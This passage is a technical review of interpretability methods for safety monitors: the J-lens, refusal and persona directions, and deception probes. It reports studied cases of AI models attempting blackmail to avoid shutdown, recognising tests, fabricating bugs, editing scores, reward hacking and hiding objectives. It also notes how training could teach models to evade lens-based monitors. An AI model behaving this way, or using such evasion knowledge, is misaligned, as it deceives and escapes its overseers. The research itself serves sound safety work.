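The reading methods explain more of the difference. A nearest-neighbour method measures distance across all directions, so variation unrelated to the label makes the classes harder to tell apart. Suppose two classes lie 3 units apart along one direction, and activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of D directions. The squared distance between two points is on average 9 larger when they come from different classes than when they come from the same class, but it varies randomly with a standard deviation of about √(8D), which is 8 when D is 8 and 16 when D is 32. A nearest-neighbour reading therefore gets worse as the dimension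 rises. A linear probe that has learned the right direction uses only that direction, so it misclassifies about 7% of points in both cases.

Monitors are usually trained classifiers, so the language-model result is more relevant to them. Low dimension should help more when developers have no labels and are looking for clusters or unusual activations.

The inputs also matter. Proteins and images have different structure from language, and in a preliminary check on Llama 2 70B, Valeriani and colleagues found sentiment clearest at the first of two low points in dimension. Averaging over tokens lowers the estimated dimension, but in a test on images it did not change the shape of the curve. The choice of estimator probably explains little, since Mabrok found that two common ones agreed closely at every layer of the language models tested except the first.

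"High" and "low" are also relative. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports typical estimates between 5 and 38 in models 768 to 4,096 numbers wide. The lowest estimate in the image models, 22, is at least as high as the peaks Mabrok found in language models.

### Depth changes dimension and content together

Depth confounds all comparisons between layers, because a later layer differs from an earlier one both in its dimension and in how much computation has taken place. Suppose dimension falls steadily from 50 to 10 over 32 layers, while the model's processing steadily raises a probe's AUC from 0.5 to 0.9. The correlation between dimension and AUC is then −1, although neither affects the other. If dimension rose steadily instead, the correlation would be +1.

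The −0.43 correlation is open to this objection. Cho and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, which requires more than 50 data points with a correlation of this size, so the 11 models must have contributed several layers each. Dimension in these models mostly falls with depth, and AUC mostly rises until the best layer. Neighbouring layers are also not independent observations, because each adds an update to the same residual stream.

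Comparing models at the same relative depth would remove part of the confound, but differences in size and training data also affect probes. A controlled test would keep the layer, the model's training and the probe's labels the same, and vary the number of dimensions separately from their orientation. In the simplest version, which needs only an existing model, a researcher would project one layer's activations onto a fixed number of directions, chosen at random, by variance, or by their relation to the label in separate data. The researcher would then repeat this with different numbers of directions.

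Projection can only remove what a model has already stored, so it cannot show how the model would arrange its features if it had fewer dimensions from the start. Testing this would require training copies of a model that differ only in a limit on one layer's dimension, and checking that they still predict text equally well. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that constrain the dimension of different layers. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) has part of such a design. It probes every layer of models pretrained with different penalties on large weights, and computes the rank of their attention weights. Also measuring the effective rank of their activations would allow comparisons between models at the same depth.

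Any such intervention also needs a control for its side effects. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) studies networks that first memorize their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. The researchers changed the entropy of one layer's activations during training by mixing activations from different examples, and held the overall size of the weights constant in a control condition. They still avoid calling the result causal, because the mixing may have affected learning in other ways. An experiment on probes would face the same problem, since limiting the dimension could make a property harder to read simply by making the model worse.

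Small image models provide a rough version of the test. In *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026), removing one element of the training method reduced the effective rank of the models' input vectors from 17.1 to 4.0 on handwritten digits and from 21.0 to 2.1 on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The best probe's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 60.0% on the digits but stayed at about 32% on the photographs. A linear classifier on the photographs' raw pixels also scored 32%, so neither version of the model had learned anything that made them easier for a linear probe to classify, and the steady accuracy doesn't show that low rank is harmless.

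## Do models keep their working thoughts in a small, readable set of directions?

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that, roughly speaking, a layer in the company's Claude models can have thousands of dimensions but hold only a few recognizable concepts at a time. The paper is the best evidence so far that a monitor can read some of a model's unspoken reasoning directly from its middle layers. But it gives little support to the low-rank argument, because the directions that carry this reasoning together span most of the layer. The researchers ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

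### From an activation to a list of words

To find the direction that makes a model more likely to say a given word, now or later, the J-lens starts with a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token t. This change alters the activations at the end of the network, both at the same token and at every later one. For very small changes the relationship is linear, so a square table of numbers, called a Jacobian, describes it completely. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and averaged them:

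J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t), over all passages, all t and all t′ from t onwards.

A Jacobian computed on one passage reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how the concept is used in that passage. Averaging over passages keeps mostly the general tendency.

To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result, and multiplies that by W_U, the "unembedding" matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into token scores:

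lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and sorting the probabilities gives a ranked list of words. Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token, which the paper calls a J-lens vector. When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

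Two older methods differ from the J-lens only in the matrix they use. The logit lens leaves out J_ℓ and applies the unembedding directly, which works well in late layers and poorly in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps, and without those a monitor gets little more information than it would from waiting for the text. On a question with the answer "red" and the hidden step "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

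A ranked list is redundant because related words have overlapping directions. For an inventory of what is active, Gurnee and colleagues look for a short sum of J-lens vectors vᵢ that comes as close as possible to the activation:

minimize ‖h − Σ aᵢvᵢ‖, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero.

The J-space is the set of all such sums, usually with k at most 25. The point in the J-space closest to an activation is that activation's J-space component, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

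### Readable content begins a third of the way in

Gurnee and colleagues find that the lens returns mostly noise up to about 38% of the model's depth. From there to about 92%, it returns concepts that often persist over many tokens. In the last few layers, it returns the next word of output.

Several of the statistics that mark these boundaries come from the lens itself, so the early noise could come from the lens rather than the model. One experiment avoids this problem. In 40 sentences and for 16 pairs of countries, the researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of the two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. Something in the model does change at that depth, but the experiment does not show that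 earlier layers lack readable concepts.

Roughly 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, carrying at most 10% of an activation's variance, but they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were detectable at any comma across all layers in the range, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 related words appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. A new category replaced the old one within a few words.

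This turnover affects where a monitor should be placed. In another test, the model copied a sentence while following an instruction to think about a topic and solve an arithmetic problem. The topic and the answer rarely appeared at the same token, so a monitor that sampled only one token could find the answer and miss the topic.

### A sparse code that fills the layer

J-space is not a subspace, although its name suggests one and several readers took it for one. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *A global workspace in language models* pointed out the mistake, and one added that the J-lens vectors span the whole residual stream.

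The J-space is a sparse code, so it can extend into every dimension while covering very little of the layer. For example, if a plane had three J-lens vectors 120 degrees apart and only one could be active at a time, the J-space would be just three rays from the origin. A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 6 × 10⁹⁹ ways to choose 25 directions.

The layer-by-layer measurements are evidence against the low-rank argument. In the first third of the network, the J-lens vectors lie in a small linear subspace, and their readings are meaningless. Near layer 38, the vectors come to span most of the residual stream, and the readings become meaningful at about the same point. This is the rank of the lens's directions, not of the activations, so it does not contradict the valley in other models. But it means that a monitor could not isolate the readable content in these layers by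 keeping a few fixed dimensions. A monitor that kept only the directions with 90% of the variance could discard the entire J-space.

The search is easier because few directions are active at once and each is labeled with a known token. The J-lens vectors for a layer are the same in every conversation, so a developer can compute them once and then watch for "secretly" or "fraud" without collecting examples of deception.

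A rough calculation shows how such a small share of variance can be readable, and how easily that can fail. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, 25 equally strong and nearly perpendicular J-lens directions share 10% of an activation's squared length, and the other 90% is spread evenly across all dimensions. Each active direction then stands 4.3 standard deviations above the background, and among 100,000 tokens about one unrelated token reaches that level by chance. If the share is 5%, each active direction stands only 2.9 standard deviations above the background, and about 160 unrelated tokens reach that level. A ranked list would then be mostly noise, but the reading for one word chosen in advance could still be informative.

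Lower rank may help the model share information between tokens, which is different from helping a monitor read it. Gurnee and colleagues found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content from one token to later ones. These heads are concentrated in the first half of the readable range, where the J-lens vectors have their lowest effective rank within that range. An attention head can carry only a limited number of dimensions, so it can pass on a larger share of the J-space where the rank is lower.

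### Does the model compute with these directions?

Like a probe, a lens could find directions that the model does not use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside an activation and see whether the output follows. They put the J-lens vectors of the two tokens side by side in a matrix V, compute the activation's coordinates along them, c = V⁺h, and write back

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

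where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and σ swaps the two coordinates. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, a swap of the hidden step changed the top answer accordingly in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The privilege test checks whether the J-space is only one of several places where a model stores a usable copy of a concept. The researchers took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held a median of 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped its choice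 for another item along either the J-space component or the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Swaps that put the new item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space component (6–7% of variance) | 59% |
| Remainder (about 93% of variance) | 5% |

When they held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed, the remainder's effect fell to zero. So even that 5% depended on later layers rewriting the concept into the J-space.

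Two features of the test make the contrast look larger than it is. First, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size before applying them. The J-space component is only about a quarter as long as the full concept vector, so rescaling strengthened it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The test shows that the component's direction is more effective at equal strength, but it doesn't show how the two parts compare at their natural strengths. Second, the test measures which word the model says, and J-lens vectors are by construction the directions that make a model say words.

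The same test on two-step reasoning is less circular, because the model never outputs the hidden step. Gurnee and colleagues used other prompts that imply the same concept, rather than the lens, to estimate a direction for each hidden step. The J-space component explained 10–15% of that direction's variance. On 90 questions, swapping this component changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they held the J-space coordinates fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of cases.

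In the readable range, the weights of the next feedforward block amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. This supports the argument that a concept read by many circuits would tend to have a shared direction.

### Work that bypasses the J-space

Many computations do not need the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The swap changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but only the first task depended on it. The pattern was the same across eight passages.

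In other tasks, the information does not appear in the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long the line was, the numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. This experiment used 11 passages.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers and tested the model on 14 tasks. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions, but accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero when the band was wide. Performance on school math problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The lens is therefore most useful when the model doesn't write out its reasoning, and a text monitor covers part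 of what the lens misses.

They describe the computations that bypass the J-space as "automatic", and warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic too if training reinforced it often enough. A commenter in the LessWrong thread offered a different explanation, that some tasks use internal states that match no single token, or hold spare copies of the information. Under either explanation, a monitor that reads only the J-space can miss content that influences the model. Viswanath used text descriptions of activations to examine this content in Llama-70B, and found that it affected the model even when the model denied that anything was there.

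### What the lens showed in safety audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts in which a Claude model had behaved badly or might do so, and to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

| Case | Models | Material | Words in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 prompts, 30 runs each with and without removal | "leverage", "threat", "fake", "fictional" |
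| Planted search results | Opus 4.5 | 1 transcript | "fake", "injection", "fraud" |
| Fabricated bug, edited scores, hidden correction, self-approval | Opus 4.6 | 1 transcript each | "panic", "manipulation", "secret", "fraud" |
| Reward hacking | 4 checkpoints | 40 coding prompts | "fake", "secretly", "trick" |
| Hidden objective | 1 trained model and 1 baseline | 3 kinds of prompt | "reward", "bias" |

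In the blackmail scenario, the model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" as it read about the plan. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model represented the situation as staged.

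To find out whether this affected the outcome, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, including "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". The model then said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the remaining runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognizing a test.

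Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned this result in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had asked him to write. He suggested that removing these directions may only stop the model from saying words such as "test". A model is more likely to act as if it is in a test once it has written that it is in one, so blocking the word could change its behaviour without changing whether it silently recognises the test. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs where it did not mention a test. There is moderate statistical support for this reply. The model did not mention a test in about 52 of the original 180 runs. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the later rate of about 7%, the chance of seeing none in 52 runs would be roughly 2%. This calculation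 assumes that the runs are independent, but they are not, because they came from six prompts.

Nanda found the case of the planted search results more impressive. An automated auditor had given Opus 4.5 fake search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and the model ignored them and reported something else. The lens suggested that the model had classified the results as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation from the transcript, and sees the lens mainly as a way to generate hypotheses that other methods then have to confirm.

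The reward-hacking model came from an earlier experiment. Researchers trained it on invented documents about cheating in programming tasks, then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat, and finally on safety examples. The lens was used to look for words such as "fake" and "trick" at the start of replies to 40 ordinary coding requests. These words were essentially absent in a clean baseline but common at all three later checkpoints, including the one after the invented documents alone, before the model had practised any cheating. The lens may therefore have been detecting what the model had read as much as what it was disposed to do. Nanda found this case unremarkable because he suspects that broad misalignment of this kind has a prominent direction that many methods could find.

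The last model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its replies, even when the question was a simple multiplication. The lens did not show either word in a baseline model, nor did the logit lens show them in the trained model. Nanda was again very impressed, but noted that this sort of training can make a model represent its narrow subject all the time. An aim acquired as a by-product of ordinary training might leave a weaker trace.

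### How often would it be wrong?

The audits show that the lens can surface a revealing word when people already have a reason to look. A monitor that runs on all traffic also needs a low rate of false alarms, and the evidence that the lens meets this requirement is weaker.

Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for whether Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test. The score compares the lens readings for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for 100 unrelated words. They checked it against a natural-language autoencoder, a system that describes activations in sentences, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. On the flagged positions and a sample of the others, the score had an AUC of 0.853. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raises false alarms on 1% of the unflagged positions would catch only about 20% of the flagged ones.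 Over the full set, that means about 40 correct alarms and 940 false ones. The autoencoder may also have mislabeled some positions, so the true error rate is unknown. The researchers present the score as a proof of concept and expect more words and a second check by a language model to improve it.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread tested the lens on examples for which the right answer was known. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The model sometimes followed the hint and sometimes worked out the correct answer. The commenter discarded every example in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint, so that the transcript would not openly reveal which had happened. The commenter then chose a list of words to look for in the lens, using two phrasings of the hint, and tested whether it could separate the two groups on 282 examples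 with three other phrasings. The lens seemed useful for suggesting hypotheses but did not beat a simple count of the words in the transcript. The test covered one property in a small model, and following a hint involves less deliberation than planning blackmail. But it did compare the lens with the simplest possible text monitor, which the audits did not do.

An automated investigator has also used the lens to judge 18 claims about Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. It did about as well with the J-lens as with the natural-language autoencoder on four transcripts, and clearly worse on two. In one of those two, the model had answered an English message in Russian, and the claim was that it had represented the user as Russian from the first words, but the lens showed nothing Russian that early. The answer key came from an earlier study that used the autoencoder, so the investigator lost points whenever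 the lens disagreed with the autoencoder, even if the lens was right.

### Attempts to reproduce the findings

Nanda and two students built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 passages. Gurnee and colleagues had found that as few as ten give nearly the full benefit, which makes the method practical for large models. Nanda and his students reproduced the main effects in weaker form. Swaps changed the model's reports only slightly, and the layer ranges were less clearly divided. Tests with hidden steps in another language and with misspelled words succeeded, but tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model is weaker or the setup had mistakes.

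The two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. In Qwen, swapping the hidden step worked, but swapping the answer directly always worked better. In Claude, swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network, as expected if the model first finds "France" and then "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions simple enough for Qwen used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other. The replication therefore supports the claim that another company's model has readable intermediate concepts, but adds little to the evidence that models use them for multi-step reasoning.

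*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that, on 60 new prompts, the J-lens predicted the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made no difference. This is consistent with Anthropic's study, which also found the J-lens to be the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token. The J-lens is meant to detect concepts that the model is using, and those are often not the next word. It also did worse on the five tokens after that, which is harder to explain because it averages over later tokens to capture what a model might say in future. Neither test covered hidden intermediate steps, and GPT-2 is tiny and unusually well suited to the logit lens.

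The same experiment shows how massive activations can distort the J-lens's results. Leaving the first 16 tokens of each passage out of the average improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and leaving out 32 improved it to about 400. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the J-lens returned commas and other common tokens, which made it appear to perform best at seven layers. The remaining entries came from dimensions known for massive activations. Nanda's group had skipped the first four tokens because of massive activations.

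### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens can show only single tokens. In the blackmail transcript it showed "black", which a reader had to recognize as the start of "blackmail", and "prompt injection" appeared as two separate words. How much this hides depends on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found that a token meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when the model read an ambiguous sentence. Pushing activations away from such phrases made the model less likely to recognize puns. An English-language model may represent something similar but have no single token for it, so it would not appear in the lens.

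Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the lens to about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word w, they collected passages for which w would be the natural next word and averaged the activations just before it. With μ_w for that average, μ for the average over all words and Σ for the covariance, the word's direction is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is essentially the best linear probe for "about to say w". On 126 questions whose hidden step was one to four tokens long, its success stayed roughly constant with length, while that of the J-lens fell sharply. But the new directions sometimes jumped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to list the words in advance.

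A list of words also leaves out how the words relate. "Deceive", "user" and "assistant" could mean that the model plans to deceive the user, that the user is trying to deceive the model, or that the model is refusing to help with a story about deception. An overseer usually has to go back to the transcript to tell these cases apart.

### Training can change what the lens shows

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues deliberately changed the contents of the J-space. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. They never trained its behaviour in the tasks themselves. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report on each. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.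 Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

This is stronger causal evidence than the blackmail experiment, because the untrained model controls for the side effects of removal. It also exposes a weakness, since training that can put reassuring words into the J-space could presumably take incriminating ones out. Commenters in the LessWrong thread warned that penalizing a model for suspicious readings might teach it to reason in ways the lens can't detect, much as penalizing suspicious written reasoning can teach a model to hide that reasoning. Nobody has yet tested whether the J-lens would still work after such training.

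## How are intentions stored, and how reliably do probes detect them?

The J-lens lists whatever nameable concepts are active at a token, while most monitors target one trait, such as refusal or dishonesty. For several traits, shifting a layer's activations along one or a few directions can switch the behaviour on or off, even when the layer has thousands of dimensions. Probes for such traits often work well on cases like their training data but badly on new kinds of cases.

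### Refusal: one direction or several?

A chat model that declines a request usually does so from its first words, so researchers can look for the decision in the activations just before the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At every layer, and for each template token between the instruction and the reply, they computed a candidate direction by subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other instructions, so the layer it comes from varies from model to model.

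Removing the component along the refusal direction r from every activation sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding r at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the physical benefits of yoga. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used the same method to extract refusal directions at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of model depth, all within the middle layers.

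The difference between two averages is always a single vector, so this method cannot reveal that a trait has several directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions, of the form

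λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0,

where the b's are perpendicular and n is as high as five. Every direction in a cone controls refusal. A monitor that reads only b₁ would therefore miss a refusal that the model represents along b₂.

Two perpendicular directions may be part of the same mechanism, because removing one can change what later layers write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that are unaffected when the others are removed, and still found more than one.

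Counting directions can also overstate the number of mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that all the kinds share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each.

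### Harmfulness is stored apart from refusal

A probe for refusal is a poor detector of harmful requests because it misses those the model accepts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template text after the instruction. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, but by whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt, where harmful requests that it would accept sat among harmless ones.

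To check that harmfulness and refusal were different concepts, the researchers added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, so the model now had to answer "Certainly" for a harmful instruction and "No" for a harmless one. Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter pointed out that answering "No" differs from declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mostly trigger words associated with refusal.

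The harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. Even so, on Qwen2, a detector based on the two clusters caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal representation of harmfulness. Developers of a monitor therefore have to choose the right token as well as the right layer.

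### Personas and broad misalignment

Researchers use the same subtraction to find directions for character traits, called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait by taking the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of responses. Subtracting the vector from the model's activations suppresses the trait, and measuring activations along the vector monitors it. The method again assigns each trait one direction by construction, so it does not show that the trait is one-dimensional.

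*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested an activation direction for deceptive personas in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had the model play eight deceptive and seven honest roles, then subtracted the average honest activations from the average deceptive ones at layer 40, the middle of the model. They then gave the model 27 scenarios with an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding the direction cut the average disclosure score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect. The answers also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may reduce disclosure partly by changing the model's style.

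A related structure appears in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar directions in independently trained models and influenced behaviour by intervening on them. Its own experiments compare three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each trained on a different harmful dataset. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were in the same positions in all three versions.

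In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any such training. Nadaf gave the model the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, so any difference in activations had to come from the description. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four strongest directions out of 5,120. The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

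Nadaf then intervened at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48, or 38% to 63% of the model's depth. Without an intervention, narrow training on bad examples led to misaligned answers in 27.7% of cases. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But removing the original subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so part of the reduction may be due to the training having failed. Injecting the subspace into the original model avoided this problem and produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. All of these results come from one model.

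| Trait | Dimensions | Where researchers read it | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (Arditi and colleagues) | One direction is enough to control it | Best layer in each model, just before the reply | Removal suppresses refusal; addition causes it |
| Refusal (Wollschläger and colleagues) | Cones of up to five dimensions | Same layers as the single direction | Every direction in a cone controls refusal |
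| Harmfulness (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*) | One direction per contrast, varying by type of risk | Last token of the instruction | Addition changes the model's judgement of a request |
| Deceptive persona (Al Zami and colleagues) | One, by construction | Layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B, the middle | Addition reduces disclosure |
| Broad misalignment (Nadaf) | Four per domain | 38% to 63% of depth | Removal during training prevents it; injection causes it |

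### Few directions in a wide layer

A trait can depend on a few directions in a layer that uses thousands. Let x be an activation with d numbers and R a table with r rows, one for each direction that matters. If the behaviour depends on x only through r weighted sums, then

behaviour = g(Rx),

where g can be any function. Changing x at right angles to those r directions has no effect on the behaviour, but those dimensions can still hold the topic, the grammar and everything else that the model needs. Four directions are 0.08% of a layer with 5,120. If all the directions had equal variance, the layer's effective rank would be 5,120 and the trait would still have only four dimensions.

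This version of the concentration claim has the most direct support, because researchers changed the directions and saw the behaviour change. It does not depend on a bottleneck. None of these experiments varied the layer's dimension, and the trait may not be among the high-variance directions of a layer with low effective rank. The developer still needs contrasting examples to find the right four directions among 5,120.

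The evidence is also better for broad dispositions than for specific plans. Researchers can easily ask a model to be reckless or cautious in many contexts and average the results. But a plan to hide a specific error in a file combines many features, and nobody has shown that four dimensions can represent one. An overseer who saw a high reading for recklessness would learn something about how the model is likely to behave, but not what it intends to do.

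### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Early deception probes had excellent results. In Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, researchers studied models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. They built probes from generic pairs of text in which an assistant says that it is, or is not, doing something dangerous. These probes predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is another name for AUC.)

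In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on examples of strategic deception that were not in the training data.

Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, is a harder test. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. The seven datasets include insider trading, a game that rewards misleading another player, and denials of knowledge about hazardous topics. Al Zami and colleagues trained linear probes on one dataset at a time, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Their average AUROC was 0.983 on the kind of data they were trained on, but 0.732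 on other kinds. In 6 of 30 combinations of training and test data, the probes did worse than chance.

A probe could rank lies and honest answers in opposite orders at different layers. On the denials of knowledge, a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20, a quarter of the way through the model. It scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in almost nine out of ten comparisons. At layer 40, its AUROC was 0.936.

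Even the probe at layer 40 detected none of the 139 lies in this dataset at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. AUROC compares lies with honest answers in the same dataset, but the threshold comes from different data. If the threshold is 9, and honest answers in the new dataset score about 2 and lies about 4, the probe ranks them almost perfectly but flags none of the lies.

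Setting a separate threshold for each dataset, so that the probe flags 1% of that dataset's honest answers, removes this problem. On Llama, the probe then caught an average of 32% of lies. A direction built from a larger set of roles, including some that deny knowledge they have, caught 47%. No detector in this comparison caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

On Llama, the role-based direction also transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset, with an AUROC of 0.916. But it did worse than those probes on Qwen2.5-72B, at 0.453 compared with 0.559. Training on more varied lies may help as much as a special method. On Llama, a probe trained on the other five datasets together did about as well as the role-based direction when the researchers left out the denials of knowledge.

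*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that some probes fail because of their training examples, not because information is missing. It cites an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar data after reinforcement learning, although that training had not used the probe. In its own experiments, probes for whether an answer is true scored near zero when the model deceived if they had been trained only on contexts where the model followed honest instructions. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the final layer. This is probably because "this is true" and "this is what I am about to say" always coincide when a model is honest, so a probe trained only on honest contexts can learn either, and the two differ when the model lies.

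A deception signal also appears to carry over between models. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 shared reference points, which gives 48 comparable numbers for models of any width. A probe trained on Qwen then detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and the signal also carried over to other languages and other ways of eliciting the lie. These results show that instructed deception has something in common across these models, but not whether the same signal appears when a model lies about what it knows or has learned to deceive during training.

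Methods that use more than one direction also did better in the latest competition results. Aletheia's Quest, held in 2026, tested detectors on models trained or instructed to lie. Al Zami and colleagues ran their own detectors on eight of its ten datasets. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth among 30 published entries. The role-based direction averaged 0.705 and would have come 11th. The best entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

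### Probes in production

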